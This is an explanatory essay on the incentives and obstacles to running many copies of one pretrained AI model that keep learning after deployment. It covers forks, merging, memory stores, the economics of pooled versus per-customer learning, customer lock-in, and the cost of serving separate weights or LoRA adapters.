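# Running many copies of one pretrained AI model that each keep learning: incentives and obstacles

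## What it means to run many copies that keep learning

A large AI model can run as thousands of identical copies at once because training produces a file, which a computer can easily duplicate. Most copies in use today also stay identical. A user can spend a whole day correcting one copy without changing the underlying model. Researchers and companies want systems that keep learning after release, and a developer who had one would have to decide how what each copy learns should affect the others. The copies could learn separately, all update one shared model, or learn separately for a while and then be merged. The choice depends largely on whether anyone can combine what the copies learn separately without losing some of it or causing harm, such as revealing one customer's secrets to another.

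### Weights, training and copies

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. The trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, and skills such as French or bookkeeping are spread across the network, with no separate section for each.

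In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which can take tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on smaller, more selective material, such as worked examples of good answers or tasks on which the developer rewards success. Developers do much of the fine-tuning before release. The pretrained state is the model's weights after all this main training, and every copy starts from it.

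An instance is one running copy of a model. Two instances with the same weights respond alike to the same input, apart from randomness in how they choose words. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, recounts the usual defence of running many copies of one model. It holds that models learn far less efficiently than people, but the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. That saving applies to what the model learned before it was copied, but anything a copy learns afterwards stays in that copy until someone finds a way to transfer it.

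A copy becomes a fork when further training changes its weights. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and θᵢ the weights of fork i. The difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, which researchers call a task vector, gives the change in each weight. Training a fork takes fewer resources if it keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. In the common low-rank adapter (LoRA), a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns stays fixed, and the network uses W + BA instead, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For d = 4,096 and r = 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

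### Why an instance forgets

Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights. The explainer warns that if every piece of feedback altered the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time. Researchers call a sharp loss of earlier abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. They described the problem as early as 1989, and it occurs because new training alters the same weights that store the old abilities.

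Within a session, an instance can still use what the user tells it. The model processes each new request together with the conversation so far, called its context, so a correction at ten o'clock can shape an answer at eleven. When the session ends, the instance loses that context. In a blog post that VentureBeat quotes, the AI company Anthropic describes the problem this causes for long projects: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

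Products partly make up for this with a memory store, a set of records outside the weights that an instance reads in later sessions. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simple version in which Claude, the company's model, can create, read, update and delete files in a directory. Claude opens the files when a task needs them, which keeps old notes from filling the context. A chatbot that knows a user's job weeks later is typically reading such a record.

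### What can change during deployment

Continual learning means lasting changes to a system during deployment that add knowledge or skill, ideally with no loss of old ability. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, puts the idea into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The symbol θₙ stands for the weights after n updates, sₙ for whatever the system retains outside the weights, and eₙ for new experience, such as records of past work and any feedback on it. U is the procedure that learns from this experience, and it may change θ, s or both. When the weights are frozen, all the learning goes into s. All 17 combinations of model and software that the CLE Team tested worked this way.

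Suppose a developer copies one model to 1,000 firms, one of them an accounting firm. In its first months there, the copy learns to spot supplier invoices that someone has entered twice, which the bookkeeping software's own check misses because the number was slightly altered the second time. It also learns that one client, a builder, runs short of cash every August and pays his suppliers late. The general skill of spotting duplicates would help any firm that keeps books. The private fact about the builder is useful to the accountants, who know not to raise an alarm in August, but could hurt him if a supplier or a bank learned it. The accounting firm might like to keep both to itself, but everyone else would be best off if the skill reached all 1,000 firms and the fact stayed at the accounting firm.

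Five parts of the system could hold these lessons. The context could include transcripts of corrections from earlier sessions. A memory store could hold a line of text about each correction. The scaffold, the software that controls when the model runs and what it reads, could gain a rule that every month-end begins with a search for near-identical invoice numbers. The copy could write a small program for that search and save it among its tools. Further training could change the weights so that the copy notices such invoices without a reminder.

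*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that text in the context works at once and leaves the weights intact. However, that text takes up limited room and adds computation whenever the model reads it. Lessons stored in the weights don't take up that room, but updating weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. Researchers disagree about how far notes can replace weight updates, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how the environment changes. Notes also let a developer with many copies read a single lesson, pass it to another copy or delete it, which nobody can yet do reliably with lessons stored in weights.

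### Four designs

A developer can arrange the copies in four basic ways, which differ in where a lesson sits and whom it reaches.

| Design | Where the lesson sits | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copies | In notes, tools and other records outside the weights | Whoever can open those records, by default one firm |
| One shared model | In a single set of weights, trained on everyone's use | Every firm, after the next update |
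| Separate forks | In the weights or adapter of the copy that learned it | The firm that uses that copy |
| Periodically merged forks | In one fork at first, then in the common weights | One firm at once, the others after a merge, if the lesson survives it |

With frozen copies, the accounting firm's instance writes down both lessons and reads them the next morning, while the other 999 instances start the day with neither. An agent can learn this way. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed, after receiving verdicts and corrections on its work. A lesson spreads when other instances are allowed to open the file that contains it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the risks of such systems, predicts that instances will share memory stores. Its early example is several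 instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, working from one common instruction file. The accounting firm could share its note on invoices and keep the one on the builder private. Memory can also be shared only across related tasks. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), a language model assigns each new task to a cluster of related past work, which has its own memory system, or opens a new cluster.

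A shared model relies on pooled learning, in which the developer uses experience from many instances to update one set of weights. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a working example with 96 robots. The robots send in data from their work, and a training system uses the successful runs to improve their shared policy, the model that chooses their actions, and returns it to the whole fleet. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, imagines the same for office work, with a base model that changes every day based on millions of sessions. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests a small version with one, two or four users, each with 25 tasks that no other user has. The users share everything the system retains, including both notes and weights, and this shared material can change only between rounds.

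If the accounting firm's sessions go into such a pool and the training works, every firm can catch the doubled invoices after the next update, including the accounting firm's competitors. The fact about the builder can spread the same way. One mention among millions may leave no usable trace in the weights, and frequent mentions may leave a clear one, but the developer cannot tell which has happened by inspecting the weights. A model that has seen many of the builder's ledgers might also begin to expect trouble every August from clients who have none. And firms can teach contradictory lessons. If one books a yearly software licence as a single cost and another spreads it over twelve months, both may be following sound house rules, yet training on one firm's practice works against training on the other's. This is called interference, where one lesson is lost because another changes the same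 weights in an incompatible way.

Separate forks avoid that conflict because their lessons are never combined. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe how an agent can specialise in its own environment, perhaps one code repository or one database, while the base model stays unchanged for everybody else. The accounting firm's fork keeps both lessons unless its own later training erases them, and the builder's secret cannot reach another customer through the weights. But each of the other 999 copies must discover the doubled invoices by making the mistake itself, which is the waste that *Routed Continual Learning* is meant to prevent. Patel expects a greater variety of AI minds once copies learn from different experience. Forks with fully changed weights also lose the efficiency of serving thousands of users' requests in one batch. A fork can fall behind when the developer releases a better model,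 because the firm's task vector records changes to the old weights and there may be no direct way to apply it to the new ones.

Merged forks are an attempt to have the benefits of both separation and sharing. Each copy learns on its own for a time; then the developer computes one set of weights from all the forks, sends it out as the new starting point, and the cycle begins again. The simplest merge is an average:

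θ_new = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₁₀₀₀) / 1000

If all 1,000 forks have changed the weights in the same way, averaging them preserves the full change. If only the accounting firm's fork has learned about doubled invoices, its change enters the merged model at a thousandth of its original size. The effect on behaviour need not shrink in the same proportion, but the merged model could well lose the lesson. Details of the builder's troubles in August fade for the same reason, so plain averaging gives some crude privacy, but it also removes rare expertise. The developer could instead add up the task vectors at full strength, but then 1,000 sets of changes would apply to the same weights and would quite likely interfere with each other. Patel grants that pooling forks back into a main model may be harder than updating one user's weights. He expects a solution eventually but does not say what it would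 be.

A developer can combine what forks have learned without merging the finished forks. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, so the developer could have the accounting fork work through invented ledgers and train the common model on its answers, leaving the builder out. In federated learning, many devices or organisations send model updates, but no raw data, to a server that combines them. The ledgers then stay at the firm, although the update it sends is still derived from them. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) extends the approach from weights to an agent's memories, tool use and business rules. Its method abstracts and protects private experience, aggregates it, and then adapts the result to each local setting.

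A developer can combine designs, keeping the invoice skill in weights that all the firms share and the builder's habits in a file that only his accountants can open. Someone then has to sort the lessons into shared and private ones. A clerk could sort written notes line by line. Lessons learned through training have to be sorted in the data before the update, because training on a session in which the accountants discuss both a doubled invoice and the builder's habits in August can change the weights for both at once.

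## Economic arguments for and against letting copies keep learning

Sorting lessons, training on them and sending them to other firms costs money, so a developer will do this only if the lessons are worth more than the expense. Copying a finished model saves money, and the economic question is whether learning after the copying can bring a similar saving.

### Training once and copying

*Train once, deploy many*, an essay by Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) for the AI research group Epoch AI, expresses the saving from copying as a formula. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. Nobody could justify spending as much on educating one person as training a model costs, because that person can only do one person's work.

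Let T be the computation a developer spends on training and I the computation it spends on running copies. The essay makes two assumptions. With training held fixed, doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. The developer can also trade one kind of computation for the other, so that dividing T by some factor x leaves output unchanged if I rises by a factor of x^c. Together these give

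output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is exactly 1, a developer with twice as many chips can double both T and I and get four times the output, since it runs twice as much computation and each unit of computation achieves twice as much. The trade-off holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, and the formula leaves out the fall in prices that a large increase in AI work might cause. Still, high fixed costs of this kind favour large developers. Vipra and Korinek (2024) expect economies of scale and scope to concentrate the market for the most capable models, though they expect competition among less capable models to stay quite intense.

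All the learning in this formula happens before the copying. Later lessons bring the same saving only if the developer can spread them to other copies. Suppose it costs $2,000 in staff time and computation to teach one copy to spot doubled invoices. That comes to $2 a firm if 1,000 firms can use the lesson, but the total is $2 million if 1,000 forks each have to learn it separately. Separate learning wastes nothing in the case of the fact about the builder, because only his accountants need it.

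### Older arguments about copied minds

Futurists considered many of these arguments before language models existed, in discussions of whole brain emulations, programs that would reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described two ways to profit from copying an emulation. An employer could save its state when it was rested and working at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If the task required preparation, the employer could let the emulation learn the material first, save it again, and copy the prepared version. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of less than about an hour.

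His second method was a kind of breeding, in which the employer would teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. In a seminar from the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) extended his general argument about copies to any intelligent software.

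Both methods let copies learn without merging them. This avoids interference but loses whatever only the deleted copies knew. If one copy learns to spot duplicate invoices and another learns to catch wrong dates in contracts, an employer who keeps only the better copy loses the other's skill. The employer could instead have a single copy do both jobs in turn, but that takes longer and risks catastrophic forgetting.

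Shulman also saw a reason to stop copies from learning for long. Experience might change their values, so an organisation that wanted reliable workers could replace each copy with the saved original after a short period. It would then have any number of workers with the same stable motives, but none of them could build up much experience on the job.

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson, predicts an economy in which easy copying pushes the wages of emulated human minds down to subsistence and copies of one person form clans. Hanson also expects these minds to grow less flexible with experience, so that fresh copies eventually replace experienced ones. On this view, experience makes a copy more valuable for a while and then less so, and the employer has to choose when to replace it. A neural network, however, need not age as an emulated human mind would.

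Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, makes the most optimistic argument about sharing what copies learn. He argues that when an analog computer exploits the quirks of its own hardware, its knowledge is lost when that hardware fails, unless a newer machine has learned to mimic its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". Thousands of identical digital agents, by contrast, can study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

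Averaging keeps something from every copy, whereas Shulman's method keeps only the winner. But Hinton's argument is about identical agents. In ordinary large-scale training, the machines combine their changes after each small step, so the copies don't have time to drift apart. A thousand copies that have each spent six months at a different firm have already drifted apart, and Hinton's argument doesn't show that averaging would work for them.

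### Learning for one customer and learning for all

Even if sharing works perfectly, a developer has to consider how it affects prices and competition. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) presents a mathematical model of firms whose products improve with use. It is the working paper version of Hagiu and Wright (2023), published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*. In across-user learning, every customer's use improves the product for everybody, as drivers' movements improve the traffic predictions in Google Maps. In within-user learning, a customer's use improves the product for that customer alone, as a Nest thermostat adapts to one household. A shared AI model that trains on everyone's sessions does across-user learning, and a separate fork does within-user learning.

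Two firms, an incumbent and an entrant, compete on price over endlessly many periods. They have the same cost per sale, and customers know everything about both products. Each customer buys one product per period, and because customers all have the same tastes, the firm with the better offer wins the whole market. Firm i's product is worth

sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ)

to a customer, where sᵢ is its value without any learning, Nᵢ is the firm's experience and fᵢ is its learning curve, which rises to a ceiling. With across-user learning, Nᵢ measures all the customers the firm has ever served. With within-user learning, it is the number of times the firm has served this particular customer. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives the present value of one unit of money received a period later.

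The entrant wins every period if its product is better by at least Δ without learning, that is, if s_E − s_I ≥ Δ. Otherwise the incumbent wins every period. The threshold is

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δʲ [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the incumbent's average lead in learning from now on, calculated by giving less weight to later periods and treating each firm as if it served the customers throughout.

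The lead can be worth less than it looks. Suppose learning adds nothing to a product's value at first, 6 after one period of experience, and 10 after two or more, and δ is 0.9. If the incumbent has learned everything and the entrant nothing, the incumbent's product is ahead by 10 today. But the entrant would need only two periods to catch up, so Δ is 1.36. An entrant whose basic product is better by 1.5 will therefore win, provided it can afford to sell at a loss while it learns.

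Δ is the same for both kinds of learning, but the profits are very different. Suppose the two basic products are equally good, so the incumbent wins. With across-user learning, it can charge 10 above cost in every period, for a total present value of 100, because one customer who leaves does not improve the entrant's product. With within-user learning, a customer who leaves will have a fully adapted product after two periods, so the incumbent can charge only 1.36 above cost to keep him, for a total of 13.6. Hagiu and Wright prove that the winner earns more from across-user learning whenever at least one firm still has something to learn.

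The lower price depends on customers looking ahead. If they consider only how good each product is today, the incumbent can charge the full 10 with within-user learning too. For example, an accounting firm that judges AI suppliers on this month's performance would compare its own well-trained copy with a rival's new one, and would pay more to keep it.

The two kinds of learning also hold customers in different ways. Within-user learning makes a product harder to leave as it adapts to the customer. With across-user learning alone, a customer can leave without losing anything personal, but the alternative is worse for everyone. When a product learns in both ways, customers have to guess which supplier others will choose, because anyone who picks the less popular one misses out on the shared improvements and loses a personal history by switching later. Hagiu and Wright show that if everyone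 expects the incumbent to keep its customers, it can win with the worse product, even when both products are free. An AI system with a shared model and a private adapter for each firm would learn in both ways.

Regulators might try to help an entrant by making the incumbent share its data. In the model, this can backfire, because an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to charge low prices now in order to learn. Customers lose overall when the entrant's basic product is already fairly strong, because such an entrant would otherwise have cut its prices the most.

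The evidence from real markets is thin. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, examined search data from Yahoo! and found that having more data on each user made learning across users more efficient. This suggests that learning about individual users and learning across users can reinforce each other. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), however, notes that few economic studies have examined such effects and finds little empirical support for the theory. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, adds that rivals can usually get around a firm's data advantage by buying other data, improving their algorithms or starting from open-source models.

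There is a similar dispute about AI in particular. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data arise and who can use them, more than from owning large collections. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* takes the opposite view, arguing that developers can get training data from open sources or buy it in a thriving market. That seems a fair answer for pretraining, but it helps less with workplace learning, because the corrections that accountants give their own AI are not normally for sale.

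### Patel's case for a growing lead

Dwarkesh Patel has applied similar reasoning to copies of AI models, and his view has shifted over three essays. In June of that year, Patel (2025) argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, but the models never improved with practice as his human editors had. He compared giving a model written notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and handing written instructions to the next.

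If AI systems could learn on the job, he went on, their copies could combine what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. It might then become a superintelligence quite quickly, even without better algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person in any kind of office work. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that learning from few examples might require a lot of computation, which would slow this down. He also thought that AI systems could make up for learning slowly by learning from much more data than any person sees, because many copies share the result.

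By December Patel had become more doubtful about a single winner. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel (2025) expected the first versions of continual learning to be partial, and expected rivals to work out how they were done and copy them. He noted that earlier supposed advantages, such as having more chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition between developers. He also relayed the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might do jobs and send what they learned back to a "hive mind", a central model that would learn from all of them in batches by distillation.

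In August 2026 Patel put more weight on the leader's advantage. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* describes a loop in which the best model attracts the most difficult and useful work, receives the most feedback and so improves further. A developer that kept a finished model to itself would fall behind. Patel's example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic used internally from February but released to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from use, Mythos would have missed four months of learning from public use.

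Patel also expects customers to find it hard to change supplier. Today a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. If the AI had spent several months learning an organisation's ways, switching would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, and the supplier could charge a high margin. Patel thinks developers might subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions, especially on difficult and valuable work, much as Google gives away search. They might also withhold their best models from customers who don't allow it.

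### What the thousandth copy adds

Patel's own December essay supplies a good test of the loop he described in August. He thought that each of the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal from its work and the next 1,000 less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. The gains, he suggested, might follow a power law in the number of instances. He gave no exponent, so the one below is an assumption. Suppose that a model which has learned from n instances, each with a year of work behind it, fails at a share

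F(n) = 20% × n^(−0.2)

of its tasks, and that the developer can pool the lessons without loss.

| Instances contributing | Share of tasks failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 2,000 | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3% |

Going from one instance to 1,000 cuts the failure rate by 15 percentage points, and the next 1,000 instances cut it by only about 0.65 points. No single customer would notice what the millionth instance adds, but the developer can pass each improvement to every copy. If each instance does 1,000 tasks a year, one more instance's lessons prevent about ten failures a year across a fleet of 1,000, and about two and a half across a fleet of a million. The value of one more contributor therefore falls by only three quarters when the fleet grows a thousandfold. A developer could reasonably keep collecting lessons long after individual customers stop noticing the difference.

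A growing lead over rivals is harder to get. On this curve, a developer with twice as many instances as its rival has 13% fewer failures, whether the rival has a thousand instances or a million. For the twofold lead to sustain itself, a 13% lower failure rate would have to attract twice as many customers. It would in Hagiu and Wright's model, where every customer goes to the better offer, but real customers differ in what they need and may care more about price. With an exponent of 0.5, the advantage would be 29%, making a runaway lead more plausible, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The curve may also be wrong for research and other work full of rare problems, where later copies could keep encountering new ones.

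The same assumption can be applied to early release. If two developers have equal numbers of instances and one releases its model four months before the other, the earlier developer will have eight months of experience when the later one has four, and 13% fewer failures. Two years after the later release, the earlier developer will have 28 months of experience against 24, and only 3% fewer failures. The pressure to release early would therefore be strongest when continual learning is new, unless developers hold such systems back for safety.

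But lock-in could make a short head start matter for longer. A copy that has spent four months learning one firm's clients and habits is hard for that firm to give up, even if what it learned is of little use to anyone else. Diminishing returns across copies don't weaken this lock-in. Patel's December doubts therefore count mostly against a runaway leader, and his August prediction of high margins could still be right even if those doubts are justified. Earlier advantages did not produce a lasting winner, but that is weaker evidence about lock-in because the earlier models did not keep adapting to each customer.

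### Skills that are cheaper to teach centrally

Ordinary training is also an alternative to pooling. Patel considers the objection that even if copies could learn skills on the job, it would be more efficient for the developer to build each skill in once than for every user's copy to learn it again. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but disagrees about how much of a job consists of such skills. His example is a biologist who had to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory would not be worthwhile.

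Both of them can be right, depending on how many customers need the skill. If it costs a developer $100,000 to prepare and train a skill centrally and, as before, $2,000 to teach it to one copy at work, central training is cheaper once more than 50 firms need the skill. It is therefore cheaper for spotting doubled invoices, which 1,000 firms need, but not for learning to read one laboratory's slides.

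Pooled learning could beat both if it works. Once a single copy has learned about doubled invoices, the developer saves money if passing the lesson on costs less than the remaining $98,000. The gain is clearest for skills that perhaps ten or forty firms need, which are too rare to justify central training but common enough to make separate learning wasteful. For very common skills, it is simpler for developers to read session records (where customers allow it), notice that many instances miss doubled invoices, and write training tasks for the next release. That uses experience from deployment without any copy changing its weights.

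### Why a customer might refuse

A customer that lets its copy learn becomes more dependent on the supplier. As the product adapts, the alternatives look worse, so the supplier can charge higher fees. Hagiu asks how easily a company could switch from a customised ChatGPT to Claude after its employees had used ChatGPT for a long time. A right to transfer data might help, but he points out that the activity logs contain the provider's data as well as the user's, so it isn't obvious what the customer should be allowed to take.

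A careful customer can protect itself before the learning starts by asking for a lower price or a contract that limits later increases. It can also favor lessons stored in a form it can take to another provider. The accounting firm could give its file of notes to another company's model, which could probably use most of them, while the weights of its fork would be of little direct use in a different model. The firm might sensibly choose notes even if training the weights taught its copy more. Patel expects businesses to see the danger of lock-in, but he thinks they may have to either accept it or do without an AI that improves.

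The other reason to refuse is that the customer's work may help its competitors. The accounting firm's staff spend hours correcting their copy, and a shared update then passes the improvements to rival firms, even if no confidential records leak. Hagiu considers this problem largely solved in practice, because OpenAI and others offer companies customised models that are sealed off from the general one. But other copies can't learn from a sealed model, so this solution gives up the shared learning that made the copies attractive in Patel's account.

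Firms could all refuse to share lessons even when sharing would benefit all of them. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms has one lesson that is worth $10 to every other firm, and sharing it costs the contributor $500 in lost advantage. If every firm shares, each gains $9,990 from the others and loses $500. A firm that withholds its lesson while the others share gains the same $9,990 and loses nothing. Every firm therefore has a reason to withhold its lesson, and if they all do, none of them gains.

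Patel's subsidies and refusals of access are two ways to solve this problem. A developer could pay each firm a little over $500 and recover the money by charging the others a small part of the $9,990 that the lesson is worth to them. Or it could reserve its best model for firms that contribute, but this works only if no rival developer offers an equally good model without the condition. A uniform offer of $500 would also tend to attract the firms with the least to teach, because the firms with the most valuable skills usually have the most to lose by sharing them.

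## The cost of serving many different sets of weights

A firm that doesn't share its copy's lessons with competitors has to pay to run that copy itself. If those lessons have changed the copy's weights, its requests can no longer be batched with other customers' requests on the same chip, and each answer may cost a small firm many times more. Storing the lessons in notes or adapters avoids most of that cost, so the cost of serving a separate full set of weights matters only if a copy can't learn enough that way.

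### Why requests share the reading of weights

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies numbers representing the text by the model's weights, layer after layer. The weights are far too large to stay beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, so the chip fetches them from memory again for every new token.

With a single request, the chip uses each fetched weight for one multiplication and one addition. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, can do about 590 such operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so most of its capacity goes unused. If the chip generates the next token for 100 requests together, it can fetch each weight once and use it 100 times. This works only if all 100 requests use the same weights, so serving one request from each of 100 full forks would take 100 separate fetches.

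For each request in a batch, the chip also stores intermediate results from the earlier text, called the KV cache, and reads them back at every step. Batching doesn't reduce these reads, because no other request can use the same cache. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the cache at about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model with public weights.

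The waste also occurs mainly when the model is generating text. It can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so one accountant who submits a long ledger keeps the chip busy without requests from other customers.

### The break-even batch

The best batch size is roughly the one at which fetching the weights takes as long as the arithmetic. Let N be the model's total number of parameters (its weights), A the number that are active for any one token, and b the bytes per parameter. The chip does F operations per second and reads M bytes per second. For a batch of B requests, one step takes

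reading time = N × b / M

arithmetic time = 2 × A × B / F

The 2 stands for the multiplication and the addition. Setting the two times equal gives

B = (N / A) × (F × b) / (2 × M)

N and A differ in models like DeepSeek V3, which divide most of their layers into many small networks called experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each of these layers has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, of which each token uses 8. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token. But different requests use different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all the experts.

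NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second with one-byte numbers and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The speed assumes a shortcut for weights that include many zeros, and the datasheet from NVIDIA halves it for ordinary weights, to 1,979 trillion. The break-even batch is then

B = (671 / 37) × (1,979 × 10¹² × 1) / (2 × 3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 18.1 × 295 ≈ 5,400

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel gives a figure of more than 2,400. It comes from Reiner Pope, head of the chip company MatX, who calculated it on Patel's podcast. Pope used about 300 for the hardware, close to the 295 here, and multiplied it by 8 because he thought DeepSeek activated 32 of its 256 experts. The technical report's parameter counts give 18.1 instead of 8, which accounts for nearly all the difference between his figure and the one here. Pope also said that operators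 usually double or triple the result because real chips fall short of their listed speeds, which would raise his figure to between 4,800 and 7,200.

DeepSeek's practice fits the calculation. Each expert has to serve about 295 tokens per step before arithmetic becomes the limit, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says an expert usually handles no more than 256, with memory access as the bottleneck. Newer chips don't make small batches more efficient. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists NVIDIA's GB200 at 5,000 trillion operations per second on one-byte numbers and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which gives a break-even batch of about 5,700. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists the GB300 at 15,000 trillion operations per second on half-byte numbers with the same bandwidth, which raises the break-even batch to about 8,500.

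### What a small customer pays

A single request needs only its own 37 billion active parameters, which take 11 milliseconds to read at the bandwidth of one H100. In a full batch, each token takes 0.037 milliseconds of chip time. Serving a lone user of a full fork therefore costs about 295 times as much per token, so Patel's estimate of "100x+" is reasonable.

The penalty shrinks as the amount of earlier text in each request grows, because even the shared model has to read every request's cache separately. The table gives the cost per token of a private DeepSeek V3 fork as a multiple of the cost in a shared batch of 5,400. It assumes that chips run at their listed speeds and are never idle, and that requests spread evenly over the experts.

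| The fork's requests at once | Very little earlier text | 10,000 tokens of earlier text each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 295 | 45 |
| 100 | 51 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 5,400 | 1 | 1 |

Agents usually work with long contexts, so the right-hand column is probably closer to how firms would use a fork. At 100,000 tokens, the penalty for a single request falls to about 6, but only because the shared service is much more expensive at that length.

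Assuming that chips always have work understates the cost of serving small customers. A full fork of DeepSeek V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine H100s with 80 gigabytes each, even when nobody is using it. At $2 per chip per hour, the rent that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* assumes for the similar H800, nine chips cost about $158,000 a year. They would have enough memory left for the caches of about 70 requests of 10,000 tokens, so an accounting firm with 50 staff could probably run its work on them for a little over $3,000 per person per year. This uses the chips inefficiently, but it may still be worthwhile if the fork saves each accountant a few weeks' work.

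A customer that can wait can lower its cost per token by saving up its work. The firm could load its fork at night, check 3,000 invoices at once and then free the chips, at less than twice the shared cost per token. If the fork is already in the server's ordinary memory, loading it onto nine chips takes at least 0.6 seconds at the H100's listed connection speed, and loading it from disk would take longer.

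The firm could also buy its own machine. Zhao and colleagues point to software that runs the complete DeepSeek V3 on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens per second, because serving a single user requires so few of the parameters at each step. That is fast enough for one person willing to wait, but too slow for an office running many agents. The developer would also have to be willing to hand over the weights.

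### Adapters on a shared model

An adapter lets customers differ while still sharing most of the reading. For an input x, a layer with an adapter computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

where B and A are now the adapter's two small matrices. The server can compute Wx for all customers in one batch, and then add each customer's own B(Ax).

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes giving each expert in a mixture-of-experts model its own small adapter, with the total rank divided by the number of active experts. With a total rank of 32, DeepSeek V3's experts would get adapters of rank 4. These would contain about 1.65 billion numbers in all, or 3.3 gigabytes per customer at two bytes each. A developer with 1,000 customers would have to store 3.3 terabytes of adapters, compared with 671 terabytes for full forks. Loading one customer's adapters through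 a single connection would take at least 0.03 seconds.

The server still has to read each customer's adapter separately. For any one token it needs only the parts for the active experts, about 115 megabytes, which is the size of the cache for 1,600 tokens of text. If all 5,400 requests in a batch came from different customers, reading the adapters would nearly double the cost per token when there was little earlier text. With 10,000 tokens of earlier text, it would add about 14%.

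Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on a smaller model in *S-LoRA*. Their server keeps all adapters in ordinary memory and copies to the chip only those that current requests need. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, it handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When they instead folded each adapter into its own full copy of the model, the chip handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 copies and ran out of memory with 100. Folding was faster only with a single adapter.

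Throughput held up because a chip can process only a limited number of requests at once, however many adapters are in storage. The tests were also fairly easy, since a few adapters received much of the simulated traffic and the test based on real traffic used only about 26 adapters. Sheng and colleagues describe the usual adapters of the time as changing only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates words to one another. Thinking Machines Lab found that such adapters learn markedly less than ones that change the rest of each layer, so a useful adapter could be larger than those in the test.

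*Punica* (2023) describes a similar system that loads the pretrained model onto each chip once and swaps adapters in and out. A new customer can start quickly, and the scheduler packs all customers' requests onto as few chips as possible. According to Thinking Machines Lab, by 2025 the serving programs vLLM and SGLang could both process requests for different adapters in the same batch.

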